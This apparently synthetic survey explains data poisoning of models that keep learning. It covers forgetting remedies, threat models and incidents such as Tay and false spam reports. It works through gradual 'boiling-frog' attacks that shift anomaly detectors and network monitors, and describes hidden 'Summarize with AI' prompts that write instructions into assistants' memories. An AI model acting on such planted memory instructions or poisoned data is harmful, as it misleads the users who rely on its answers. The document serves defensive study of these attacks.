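# Data poisoning of models that keep learning: how chosen sequences of examples steer them, and how to defend against it

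## Models that keep learning, and how their data can be poisoned

Data poisoning means changing or adding training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Most machine-learning models train once, on a dataset their developers assembled beforehand, and their parameters then stay fixed. Others keep learning from a stream, which is a sequence of examples in order of arrival. Anyone who can write to the stream has some influence over what the model does later. An online learner updates after each example or small batch. A continual learner trains on a sequence of tasks, usually without full access to the data from earlier ones.

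Companies have long used recommender systems that keep learning. *WeiPS* (2020), which describes a framework for large-scale online learning, names ByteDance, Baidu, Alibaba and Weibo as companies that train on user feedback in real time, because a model of users' interests slowly loses accuracy if it isn't kept up to date. Language models tend to change more slowly. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), providers update deployed models centrally, in cycles of weeks to months, not after each conversation. Some cycles are now far shorter. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, which makes a code editor, describe collecting billions of tokens of user interaction with their coding model, turning users' responses into a reward signal, and releasing a new version as often as every five hours.

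### The update rule

All of these systems fit one general form:

$$\theta(t+1) = F(\theta(t), z(t))$$

Here $\theta(t)$ is the state of the model after $t$ updates, $z(t)$ is the example or batch that arrives next, and $F$ is the training procedure. A poisoner supplies some of the $z(t)$ and can change $\theta$ only through them.

Usually $\theta$ means the weights of a neural network, but it can cover anything that persists from one update to the next. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes the memory stores and skill libraries that language-model agents build up outside their weights. It judges whether a system has learned during use by whether the change persists. Extra search or sampling may improve the answer to one query, but it usually leaves the system unchanged.

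The commonest simple choice of $F$ is online gradient descent. For a model with weights $w$ the update is

$$w(t+1) = w(t) - \eta(t)\,\bigl[\nabla \ell(w(t), z(t)) + \nabla \Omega(w(t))\bigr]$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how badly the model does on the new example. Its gradient $\nabla \ell$ points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, so the update steps the other way. The regularizer $\Omega$ keeps the weights small, and the learning rate $\eta(t)$ sets the length of the step.

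Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, work with a linear classifier of this kind, and its arithmetic is easy to follow. Each example has a feature vector $x$ and a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. With the logistic loss, and leaving the regularizer aside, one update adds

$$\frac{\eta\, y\, x}{1+\exp(y\, w \cdot x)}$$

to the weights. If the classifier is undecided about $x$, then $w \cdot x = 0$ and the weights move by half of $\eta y x$. If it already gives the right answer with confidence they hardly move, and if it is confidently wrong they move by nearly the full amount. A mislabelled example therefore pushes hardest exactly where the model was doing well. The push still has a ceiling: with $\eta = 0.1$ and examples of length at most 1, no single example can shift the weights by more than 0.1.

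A high learning rate lets a model adapt to a changing world, but it also lets one bad example move the model further. Wang and Chaudhuri compare a constant rate with rates that shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ and $1/t$. By the 400th example, where their streams end, the $1/\sqrt{t}$ rate has fallen to a twentieth of its starting value and the $1/t$ rate to a four-hundredth. Under the faster decay, the early examples largely determine the outcome.

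Online gradient descent, which Martin Zinkevich introduced, has a guarantee that limits its regret, the learner's total loss over $T$ rounds minus the total loss of the best single setting of the weights, chosen in hindsight. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) states that for convex losses and a suitable learning rate shrinking as $1/\sqrt{t}$, regret is at most $\frac{3}{2}GD\sqrt{T}$, where $G$ bounds the size of the gradients and $D$ the width of the region of allowed weights. Since $\sqrt{T}$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average regret per round goes to zero, whatever order the examples come in. This doesn't protect against poisoning, because regret is measured on the stream that arrived, including the poison. A learner can have low regret on a poisoned stream and still do badly on clean examples.

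### Forgetting, stability and plasticity

*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines continual learning as learning incrementally from a stream of data whose distribution changes over time. In the standard set-up, the stream is a series of tasks. While the model trains on task $k$, the data from tasks $1$ to $k-1$ are unavailable or only partly available, but the aim is a low loss on all $k$ tasks. A common test case splits MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into five tasks of two digits each. In the task-free version, the mix of digits shifts gradually, with no marked boundaries between tasks, which is closer to how data arrive in practice.

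Neural networks are bad at learning tasks one after another, because training on a new task moves the weights towards values that suit it and away from values that suited the old one. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen in 1989, and Roger Ratcliff in 1990, found that simple networks lost earlier material drastically after even a little training on something new. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the damage would be mild, because many small weight changes might mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks. McCloskey and Cohen called the loss catastrophic because it was much worse than forgetting in people, and catastrophic forgetting is now the standard name for a sharp loss of skill on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones. The same network can learn both tasks if their examples are interleaved, so limited capacity doesn't explain the forgetting. To avoid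 it, van de Ven and colleagues note, many companies don't update their networks incrementally but periodically retrain them from scratch on old and new data together, despite the cost.

Large language models also forget. Hou and colleagues report work in which domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as fine-tuning went on, and declined more in larger models within the range of 1 to 7 billion parameters. TRACE, another benchmark in their survey, showed that training on new tasks in sequence also eroded instruction following and safety behaviour, with no attacker involved. The measured loss may overstate how much the models forget. One study they cite found that part of the loss was recoverable because the knowledge was still present, and that freezing the network's bottom layers largely prevented the loss.

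A model's stability is its ability to keep what it has learned, and its plasticity is its ability to learn new things. Increasing one often reduces the other, so preventing forgetting can make it harder for the model to learn. Average accuracy doesn't show which one a model lacks. A model that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has forgotten the first task, while one with the reverse scores has failed to learn the second, but both average 50%.

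### Three families of remedy

Van de Ven and colleagues sort the remedies into six approaches, though other classifications exist. Three broad families cover most of what matters for poisoning: penalizing changes to important parameters, replaying old data, and using separate parameters for each task.

The best-known penalty is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Suppose a network has learned task A, ending with parameters $a = (a_1, a_2, \ldots)$, and now trains on task B. EWC minimises the ordinary loss on task B plus a penalty

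$$P(\theta) = \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - a_i)^2$$

The penalty grows as each parameter $\theta_i$ moves away from its old value $a_i$. $F_i$ is the parameter's entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which estimates how sharply the loss on task A would rise if that parameter moved, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the old task relative to the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that anchors each parameter and is stiffer where the parameter matters more. Moving a parameter with $F_i = 100$ adds a hundred times as much penalty as moving one with $F_i = 1$ by the same distance.

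The form of the penalty comes from Bayes' rule. What the network learned from task A becomes the prior over the parameters when task B begins. The exact prior is intractable, so EWC approximates it with a Gaussian centred on the old values $a$, narrower for parameters with a larger $F_i$. The logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic, which gives the penalty its squared term.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on a series of MNIST tasks, each with its own fixed shuffling of the pixels. With plain gradient descent, the network forgot the first task soon after training on the second began. An equally strong penalty on every parameter preserved the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second properly. With EWC, it retained the first task and learned the second. They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, with each game's score capped at 1 point for human-level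 play. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1 out of 10, while agents with EWC learned several games. Those agents also had a module for identifying the current game, short-term replay buffers and a few parameters specific to each game, so the Atari result does not test the penalty alone. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), a replication with the same title as the original paper, confirmed on shuffled and rotated digits that EWC greatly reduces forgetting but slightly impairs learning of new tasks. Penalties of this type work less well when the model must distinguish between classes that it never saw together.

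Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. Usually the learner keeps a small buffer of old examples and minimises the sum of its losses on the current and replayed data. Keeping a skill generally takes less training than acquiring it, so a fairly small amount of replay can be enough. Some versions store no examples and instead train a second model to generate them.

The third family gives each task its own part of the network. PackNet prunes the network and assigns the freed weights to the next task, while progressive networks add a new module for each task and freeze the old ones. In the extreme case, a wholly separate network for each task prevents interference between tasks but also prevents any transfer. These methods depend on identifying which task an input belongs to, which can be hard.

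None of these methods can distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones. If poisoned examples helped to shape the old values $a$, the EWC penalty protects their effects along with everything else the model learned, and the model can train repeatedly on a poisoned example that gets into a replay buffer.

### Poisoning and evasion

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines data poisoning as an attack during training in which an adversary inserts or modifies some of the training examples. It distinguishes poisoning from evasion, where the attacker alters an input to a model that has already been trained. For example, altering a stop sign so that a fixed vision system reads it as a speed limit is evasion. The system's parameters don't change, so it still reads ordinary stop signs correctly.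 Poisoning does change the parameters, so it can affect how the model handles inputs the attacker never touched. The taxonomy dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms, and 2008, against a spam filter.

Attacks on training and attacks during use are harder to tell apart when a model learns during use. A message to such a model can be a query now and a training example an hour later, so one input may serve both kinds of attack.

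### What a stream changes

With a fixed training set and a convex loss, the final weights are those that minimise the total loss, and shuffling the examples leaves that minimum where it was. In a stream the order matters. Changing the example at position $i$ changes every later model, and for online gradient descent the effect on the final weights $w(T)$ is a product:

$$\frac{\partial w(T)}{\partial x(i)} = J(T-1)\,J(T-2) \cdots J(i+1)\,p(i)$$

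Here $p(i)$ is how much $w(i+1)$ shifts when the example changes slightly. Each matrix $J(t)$ describes how the later update from $w(t)$ to $w(t+1)$ transforms that shift.

Wang and Chaudhuri used this product to search for the most damaging places to alter a stream, assuming an attacker who knew the whole stream in advance. When only the final model mattered, these places were near the end if the learning rate was constant or shrank slowly, and at the beginning if it shrank fast. The best of these attacks did more damage than one that ignored the order of the data.

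When a model learns from a stream of data, an adaptive attacker can also watch how it responds and choose the next poisoned example accordingly, whereas someone poisoning a fixed dataset has to choose all the poisoned examples before training starts.

In a regularized linear learner with small steps, each update shrinks the effect of earlier ones, so a single poisoned example gradually loses influence. But if many poisoned examples push the model in the same direction, their effects can accumulate faster than they decay. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe the same danger in continual learning, where an attacker can gradually bias the model by poisoning several tasks.

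Finally, there may be no point when anyone inspects the whole dataset. In Hu and Duan's model, the learner sees only the current task's data because the earlier data are gone. Poison that shifts the pattern of the data in many tasks can then be statistically indistinguishable from concept drift, a genuine change over time in the data or in the right answers. Fast updates also make inspection harder. Cursor's team evaluates each new version of Composer before release, but no team could read billions of tokens of training data in a five-hour cycle.

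### What an attacker may want

Attacks on models that keep learning aim at one or more of four results:

- General loss of accuracy: the model gets worse across the board.
- Forgetting of a chosen skill: new data overwrite something the model could do before.
- Failure to learn something new: the model stays poor at a task that honest data should have taught it.
- A planted error: the model gives the attacker's answer on chosen inputs and works normally otherwise.

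Most earlier work on poisoning continual learners concentrated on attacks on stability, which make a model forget what it has learned. Poisoning can also attack plasticity, the model's ability to learn new things. *Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss and Bunzel, 2026) calls data that block learning in this way "learning blockers", and gives the example of a cancer-detection system that has to learn newly discovered types of cancer. The poison can be in the batch before the one it affects, so the system may fail to learn a new cancer even when the data for that cancer are entirely clean.

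A backdoor is a planted error that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. The attacker needs to get poisoned examples into the training data and later put the trigger into an input, so Vassilev and colleagues class backdoors as requiring control of both training and test data. When the trigger is absent, the model can score as well as a clean one on every ordinary test.

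## Setting out the threat: who can write to the stream and what they know

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can change, what they know, how much they can do and what they want. Results on poisoning mean little without one, because an attacker who controls 1% of a stream can do more if they can read the model's weights before submitting each example than if they post blindly and never learn the effect.

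### Access

Attack studies often let the attacker alter other people's examples. In Wang and Chaudhuri's experiments, the attacker could rewrite a fixed number of examples anywhere in the stream. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, put the attacker between the data source and the learner, where it can change each example just before the learner trains on it. They have online shops in mind, where user data arrive one item at a time.

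An attacker usually has to break into some part of the data pipeline to alter other people's examples, but may need only an account to add new ones. Adding examples gives the attacker less influence, because all the honest ones stay in the stream. An attacker who alters 100 of 400 examples controls 25% of the training data, while one who adds 100 to the 400 controls 20%.

Some attackers can change only labels. For the logistic classifier described earlier, the effect of a flipped label has a simple form. Let $m = y\,w \cdot x$, which is positive when the classifier gets the example right. The clean example adds $\eta y x/(1+e^{m})$ to the weights, and the flipped one adds $-\eta y x/(1+e^{-m})$. Since

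$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}} + \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} = 1$$

the flip changes the update by exactly $-\eta y x$, whatever the current weights are. So the attacker can reverse a push but can't choose its direction, which is set by the features $x$.

In email, users who give feedback, for example by clicking "not spam", often control the features of an example as well as its label. Spammers can send messages to accounts they own and then report those messages as legitimate. Similarly, someone who rates a chatbot's answers also writes the prompts that produced them.

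Finally, some models adapt to the unlabeled inputs they receive during use. An attacker can influence these models just by sending queries, though researchers disagree about how realistic the stronger versions of this attack are.

### Knowledge

A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and its training method. Wang and Chaudhuri assume an attacker who also knows the whole stream and any defences. They justify this as a cautious assumption, because secrecy is a poor basis for security and attackers can often reverse-engineer a model's parameters.

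An attacker with query access sees only the model's outputs, but these can reveal a lot. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes researchers who found that ProofPoint's email filter left its model's scores in message headers, and who collected those scores by sending many emails through the filter. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview drawing on his anti-abuse work at Google, Bursztein (2018) advises operators to give attackers as little feedback as possible, to delay it, and to avoid returning confidence values.

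Attackers also differ in whether they know what data is still to come. Zhang and colleagues call attackers "clairvoyant" if they know all of it, and they put Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker in this group. Such an attacker gains nothing by watching the learner, because online gradient descent is deterministic. Anyone who has the starting weights and the full stream can compute every later model in advance.

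Zhang and colleagues' attacker knows the update rule, the starting model and the data so far, but has to guess what will arrive next, and the guesses improve with time. If the honest examples come from a fixed, finite dataset, the attacker's disadvantage compared with one who knows the exact distribution has an upper bound that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ observed examples. This relies on the distribution staying the same, and under concept drift the older observations could mislead the attacker.

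Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, study an adaptive attacker who can see the model's whole history up to the present. They don't restrict what the attacker knows because they want a certificate, a proven upper limit on the harm that any attacker within stated bounds can do. If the certificate relied on the attacker not knowing something, it would fail once the attacker found out.

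### Budget and the admissible set

The simplest limit on the attacker is $K$ edits in a stream of $T$ examples, and Wang and Chaudhuri let the attacker choose where to make them. Bose and colleagues instead assume that each arriving example comes from the attacker with probability $\varepsilon$, the poisoning rate. This could describe feedback from a large population of users, a small fraction of whom are hostile. In a stream of 400 examples with $\varepsilon$ = 10%, the attacker gets 40 examples on average, but they arrive at random times. An attacker with $K = 40$ could save all 40 edits for when they would do the most damage.

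Zhang and colleagues penalize the attacker for each change instead of capping the number of changes. The penalty can be, for instance, proportional to the distance between the original example and the altered one, and the attacker weighs the total penalty against the harm.

All these budgets also need a limit on each example, because a single example with enormous feature values could otherwise move a linear model's weights almost anywhere. The admissible set is the set of examples the learner will accept. Wang and Chaudhuri require every feature to lie between −1 and 1, and their learner replaces any example outside that range with the nearest admissible point, so an attacker gains nothing by sending one.

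This limit still allows a single example to change the weights substantially. An example with $d$ features, all equal to 1 or −1, has length $\sqrt{d}$, so a digit image of 784 such pixels has length 28. At a learning rate of 0.1, that image can shift the weights by up to 2.8, compared with at most 0.1 for an example whose length is limited to 1.

Bose and colleagues say an attacker might stay inside an admissible set because the learner normalises its inputs or because the attacker wants to avoid an outlier detector. The learner can enforce normalisation itself, but the attacker's caution limits the attack only while the detector works.

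Restricting inputs to an admissible set also doesn't limit how many an attacker can submit. Bursztein reports that in 2017 a group of 4chan users tried to lower the ranking of CNN's app by leaving thousands of one-star ratings, each of which was a valid input.

### Aim

Let $f(w)$ be the harm done by a model with weights $w$, such as its error rate on clean examples. Wang and Chaudhuri distinguish two aims. In the semi-online setting, the attacker maximises $f(w(T))$, the harm done by the final model. In the fully-online setting, every model along the way counts, and the attacker maximises

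$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(w(t))$$

Suppose an attack raises the error rate by 30 percentage points, but only in the last 40 of 400 models. It scores 30 points in the semi-online setting and an average of 3 in the fully-online one. Wang and Chaudhuri found learners more vulnerable in the semi-online setting, which makes sense because the attacker can concentrate on a single model.

The right setting depends on how people use the system. If a company trains a model on a stream for a month and then releases it, only the released version can harm users. A spam filter that sorts mail while it learns belongs in the fully-online setting.

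Other studies have no last step. Bose and colleagues measure average harm over an unlimited run. Zhang and colleagues discount the future by a factor $\gamma$ per step, so with $\gamma = 0.99$, harm 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as harm now. Zhang and colleagues' measure of harm can represent different goals: moving the model towards weights the attacker has chosen, driving it away from good ones, or causing an error on particular examples.

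### How the studies compare

| Kind of study | What the attacker can change | What the attacker knows | Limits | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning of a fixed dataset | Some examples, before training starts | Varies, but the attacker can't react to training | Usually a share of the dataset | Harm to the finished model |
| Backdoor in a fixed dataset | Some training examples, and later the test input | Varies, but the attacker can't react to training | Usually a share of the dataset | A chosen error when the trigger appears |
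| Clairvoyant: Wang and Chaudhuri | Examples anywhere in the stream | The model, training method, defences and full stream | $K$ edits in $T$ steps, and an admissible set | Harm to the final model, or to all models |
| Limited to the past: Zhang and colleagues | Every example, as it arrives | The update rule, starting model and past data | A cost for each change | Discounted harm at every step |
| Adaptive, for certificates: Bose and colleagues | Examples that fall to the attacker by chance | The model and its full history | Poisoning rate $\varepsilon$, and an admissible set | Long-run average harm |

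Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker has nearly every advantage. It has white-box knowledge of the model, can see future examples in the stream, and can choose which honest examples to replace. Zhang and colleagues' attacker can't see future examples but can alter every example. Bose and colleagues' attacker knows everything about the model but can't choose when to act, which is a real handicap.

An attack that needs the full stream in advance shows that harm is possible, but not that anyone could cause it in practice. A proof that a defence withstands such an attacker also covers weaker attackers with the same budget. But a failed attack is poor evidence of safety, even when the attacker has every advantage, because a better search might have found more harmful examples. For example, Wang and Chaudhuri note that their greedy method is prone to getting stuck in local optima.

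Some standard assumptions make attacks harder than they would be in practice. All three stream studies draw honest examples from an unchanging distribution, so there is no concept drift to mask the poisoning. The attacker's budget is also fixed, whereas real attackers can buy more accounts.

### Deployed systems

Establishing what happened in real systems is harder, especially with chatbots. A chatbot may produce an attacker's text because the text appeared earlier in the same conversation or on a web page it just retrieved. To show that learning was the cause, someone would need to find that the updated model makes the error even when it can't access the attacker's text, and confirm that the model didn't make it before the update.

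The best-known case is Tay, an experimental chatbot that was meant to learn from its users. Microsoft released it on Twitter on March 23, 2016, and took it offline within about 16 hours, after it had posted racist and sexist messages and denied the Holocaust (Ingram, 2016). Microsoft first said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." It later apologized and blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability, which it didn't specify.

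Many of Tay's offensive posts were echoes. Users had discovered that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me", which requires no learning. Other posts were replies to ordinary questions, so echoing can't explain everything. MITRE ATLAS states that attackers used the repeat function to skew Tay's dataset, and that Tay then used offensive language unprompted with innocent users. That would be poisoning in the full sense, but the public evidence doesn't separate what Tay learned that day from what it could already produce, so it is still an assumption that Tay learned from the stream.

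The evidence from Gmail is better, because it comes from someone who worked on its defences. Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead the filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts like this between late November 2017 and early 2018. This shows that attackers wrote to the stream in bulk, but not whether they changed the filter's behaviour, because Bursztein gives no figure for any loss of accuracy.

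Spammers targeted another large web mail provider before Gmail. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) studied four months of votes at that provider and found spammers using compromised accounts to vote "not spam" on their own messages. According to the paper, these false votes led to spam being labelled as legitimate, which let the senders use their addresses for longer. The paper's detection method flagged 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. The study establishes that spammers corrupted the labels and the scale of their access, but it doesn't measure how far a trained filter shifted.

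In a 2020 case, poisoned examples may have entered training data through a shared source. According to PromptRiskDB, researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and traced it to a burst of submissions to a virus-sharing platform. Someone had used a tool to generate many variants of one file. Some variants couldn't run, but they still received the family's label. Anyone training a malware detector on that feed could have taken in the bad examples, though the record doesn't show that any model was damaged.

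Several incidents in 2026 were also called "poisoning". In June, DuckDuckGo's AI search feature falsely reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, links the error to a Reddit campaign that planted fake stories, and attributes it to "poisoned training or input data". The difference between training and input data matters here. Press reports collected by the AI Incident Database say the answer cited web pages, which suggests the system had retrieved the false story rather than learned it in training.

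The same doubt applies to an experiment quoted in Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data*. A journalist spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, and leading chatbots were repeating the claim in less than 24 hours. Models are usually updated every few weeks or months, so retrieval is a likelier explanation than training, despite the title. Retrieval alone can change a chatbot's answers. 404 Media reported that researchers at Cornell did this in a sandbox, without any training, by adding promotional text to Reddit comments at the moment of retrieval.

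Attacks on an assistant's memory are closer to this report's subject. Microsoft (2026) described companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. When a user clicks, the instructions tell the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 distinct prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries. Stored memories persist between sessions, so they are part of the state $\theta$ in the broad sense, and a successful write would poison that state without changing the weights. However, Microsoft counted attempts, which give little evidence of how many assistants changed their recommendations.

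Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, does target training. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that it offers website owners links to faulty code, which they can hide in their pages for AI companies' web crawlers to collect. Its organisers want to damage language models, but Landymore notes that companies may be able to filter the data out. The project has not yet been shown to affect a model.

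### A worked example: false reports to a spam filter

Suppose that an email provider retrains its spam filter every day on that day's million user reports. An attacker owns 2,000 accounts, and each sends five false "not spam" reports a day. That makes 10,000 poisoned reports in a million:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{2{,}000 \times 5}{1{,}000{,}000} = 1\%$$

The attacker can add examples but can't alter other people's. They don't know the filter's weights or what honest users will report tomorrow. But they can send test messages to their own accounts, see which ones reach the inbox, and adjust the next day's reports, so they are adaptive and have query access. The admissible set contains any message the provider lets a user report. Since the filter is in use every day, the aim is fully-online, and the attacker probably cares more about getting their own messages through than about the filter's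 overall accuracy.

For that narrower goal, the 1% figure is misleading. If honest users send only 5,000 reports a day about messages like the attacker's, and all 10,000 false reports concern such messages, the attacker supplies two-thirds of the reports about them. An operator should therefore estimate $\varepsilon$ for each kind of message as well as for the whole stream.

The attacker's share of the training data also depends on the training window. If the filter trained on the last 30 days of reports, one day of attack would make up only 0.03% of the data, and the attacker would need to continue for a month to reach 1%. After the attack stopped, the poison would take up to a month to leave the window.

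Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute. If each account could submit only one report per day and the number of honest reports stayed at 990,000, the attacker's 2,000 accounts would supply about 0.2% of the total. The attacker would need 10,000 accounts to get back to 1%. How difficult that is depends on the price of accounts, which Bursztein says are routinely sold on black-market forums. Those 2,000 accounts are less than 0.2% of the number that Ramachandran and colleagues flagged at a single provider.

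## Estimating how far a gradual attack can shift a model

The simplest online learner keeps a running mean of the numbers it receives, and it is simple enough to work out by hand how far an attacker can push it. After each example $z$, the mean $\theta$ moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards it:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\theta + \eta z$$

This is online gradient descent on the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$. Suppose that every honest example is 0 and every poisoned one is 10, and that each arriving example is poisoned with probability $\varepsilon$, as in Bose and colleagues' model. Starting from 0, the expected mean after $t$ steps is

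$$10\,\varepsilon\,\bigl[1-(1-\eta)^t\bigr]$$

With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon$ = 5%, the expected mean reaches about 0.32 after 100 steps and settles at 0.5. Single runs typically fluctuate around that value by about 0.15. An adaptive attacker restricted to points between −10 and 10 provably cannot push the expected mean any higher.

If the poisoning stops, each clean example shrinks the shift by 1%, so after 100 clean steps it has fallen by about 63%. The learning rate affects only the speed. With $\eta = 0.001$ the mean would still end up at 0.5, but it would take ten times as long to get there and to recover. The limit is the poisoning rate times the size of the poison, so an operator can lower it by restricting either one.

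### Adding a filter

Now suppose the learner accepts only points within $r = 2$ of the current mean. It rejects a point at 10, so the attacker has to work up to it by sending points at $\theta + 2$, the furthest the filter allows. If every accepted point is poison, each one moves the mean by $0.01 \times 2 = 0.02$. After 400 of them the mean is at 8 and the filter accepts a 10. After 9,000 steps the mean has moved 180, and the filter doesn't limit how much further it can move.

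A true average, which weights every point equally, is much harder to move. Its learning rate is $1/t$, so the poisoned point at step $t$ moves it by $2/t$. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, these moves add up to only about $2 \ln 10 = 4.6$. To move the average from 0 to 8 after 1,000 honest points, an attacker would need about 53,600 poisoned ones, compared with 400 at the constant learning rate.

The drawback is that the true average also adapts slowly to legitimate changes in the data. It recovers slowly from an attack too. To halve the shift, the learner needs as many new clean points as the total number of points it has already received, and the filter has to accept them.

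### What the honest points do

Attackers rarely supply every accepted point. If they supply a share $\varepsilon$ of the stream and the filter still accepts the honest points at 0, then each poisoned point pushes the mean up by $\eta r$ and each honest one pulls it back by $\eta\theta$. The two balance on average when

$$\theta = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\, r$$

For $\varepsilon$ = 5% and $r = 2$ this is 0.105, about a fifth of the shift without a filter.

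The attacker can move the mean much further if the filter starts to reject honest points. If all the honest points are at exactly 0, this happens only after the mean passes 2, and the attacker needs more than half of the stream to push it that far. The filter then rejects every honest point, so nothing pulls the mean back. Real data are spread out, so the filter starts rejecting honest points sooner. Suppose half the honest points are at −1.5 and half at 1.5. An attacker with 25% of the stream pushes the mean towards 0.67, but once it passes 0.5 the filter rejects everything at −1.5. The remaining honest points are all at 1.5 and help the attacker raise the mean, which ends up near 2.8. By then the filter is rejecting half of all honest points, which an operator who monitors false alarms should notice.

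### Growth rates for an anomaly detector

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses this kind of filter in any number of dimensions. A centroid detector stores the mean of its training points and flags any point more than a distance $r$ from that mean. Several intrusion-detection systems have used this method, and they need regular retraining on live data because normal traffic changes.

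The attacker wants the detector to accept one particular malicious point that lies outside the radius. They can add points but can't alter anyone else's, and they know the exact state of the model. Kloft and Laskov consider this knowledge realistic, since anyone who can observe the same traffic can train nearly the same detector. The best poisoned point is always at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the target. For a running mean, taking the biggest step each time is also the best plan over the whole attack, but against other learners an attacker can do better by optimising the full sequence.

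The table gives their results for $i$ poisoned points and a detector that starts with $n$ training points. The last column applies each formula to a target five radii away.

| Detector and attacker | Shift, in radii | Needed for a shift of five radii |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all data; every new point is poison | At most $\ln(1 + i/n)$ | About $147n$ points |
| Fixed window of $n$ points; every new point is poison | $i/n$ | $5n$ points |
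| Fixed window; a share $\varepsilon$ is poison; all honest points accepted | On average, at most $\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$ | At least 83% of the stream |
| Fixed window; a share $\varepsilon$ is poison; updates stop if the false-alarm rate exceeds $\alpha$ | On average, at most $\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}+\alpha\right)/(1-\alpha)$ | About the same, for $\alpha$ = 0.5% |

Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph had already obtained the first row's logarithmic result in 2006. It doesn't carry over to a detector with a fixed window, which has to discard an old point for each new one. The shift grew linearly whether the detector discarded the oldest point, a random one or a copy of the mean. Kloft and Laskov hoped that discarding the new point's nearest neighbour would work better, because that keeps the data varied. In simulations the shift still grew linearly, and faster in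 higher dimensions.

The limits in the last two rows don't depend on how long the attack lasts, but they assume that the honest data come from an unchanging distribution centred on the original mean, with every honest point inside the original radius. The last row also assumes that someone measures the false-alarm rate on data the attacker hasn't touched, and restores a safe version of the detector when that rate gets too high. With that safeguard, the attacker gains little when the detector rejects honest points. For $\varepsilon$ = 5% and $\alpha$ = 0.5%, the limit rises from 0.053 radii to 0.058.

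Even shifts this small can be enough to let real attacks through. Kloft and Laskov tested the detector on 2,950 real web requests and 69 attacks from 20 classes, with the attacks adjusted to resemble normal requests. When the attacker supplied all the new data, replacing at most 35% of a 250-point training set was enough to get each attack through. Most of the attacks started only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. For a target $d$ radii outside, the formula gives a minimum poisoning rate of $d/(1+d)$, which ranged from 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic depending on the class. In a simulation of one case with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

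An operator can make the same estimate by measuring how far known attacks lie outside the boundary. The answer depends on the site, because 10% of the traffic to a quiet server is much easier to generate than 10% of the traffic to a busy one.

### Boiling-frog attacks on network monitors

People call a slow attack like this a "boiling frog", after the story that a frog will stay in water that heats up gradually. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues tried one on a detector that monitors a whole network for surges of traffic, such as the floods attackers use to knock a service offline, in *Antidote* (2009). Nelson's doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), describes the experiments in detail.

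The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which traffic across all the network's links varies most. The detector treats variation in those directions as normal and raises an alarm when too much variation lies outside them. The attacker first sends irregular extra traffic, called chaff, along the route they plan to flood. This shifts one of the PCA directions towards that route, so the later flood looks normal to the detector.

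The first tests used traffic from Abilene, a US research network. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of simulated floods. After one week of chaff that raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28% when the attacker could observe a single link, and 38% when the attacker knew the traffic on every link for the whole week.

In the boiling-frog version, the detector retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, leaving out any periods it had flagged. Chaff that increased traffic on the attacked links by 5% a week raised the miss rate to 50% after three weeks, while 15% a week raised it to more than 70%. To reach 50% in a single week, the attacker needed an immediate increase of about 18%. Weekly growth of 5% compounds to about 16% over three weeks, so the gradual attack needed almost as large an increase in total. But it avoided a sudden jump, and the detector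 threw out only about 5% of the chaff. At 15% a week, the detector threw out much more at first, but within about a month it was too contaminated to recognise the chaff.

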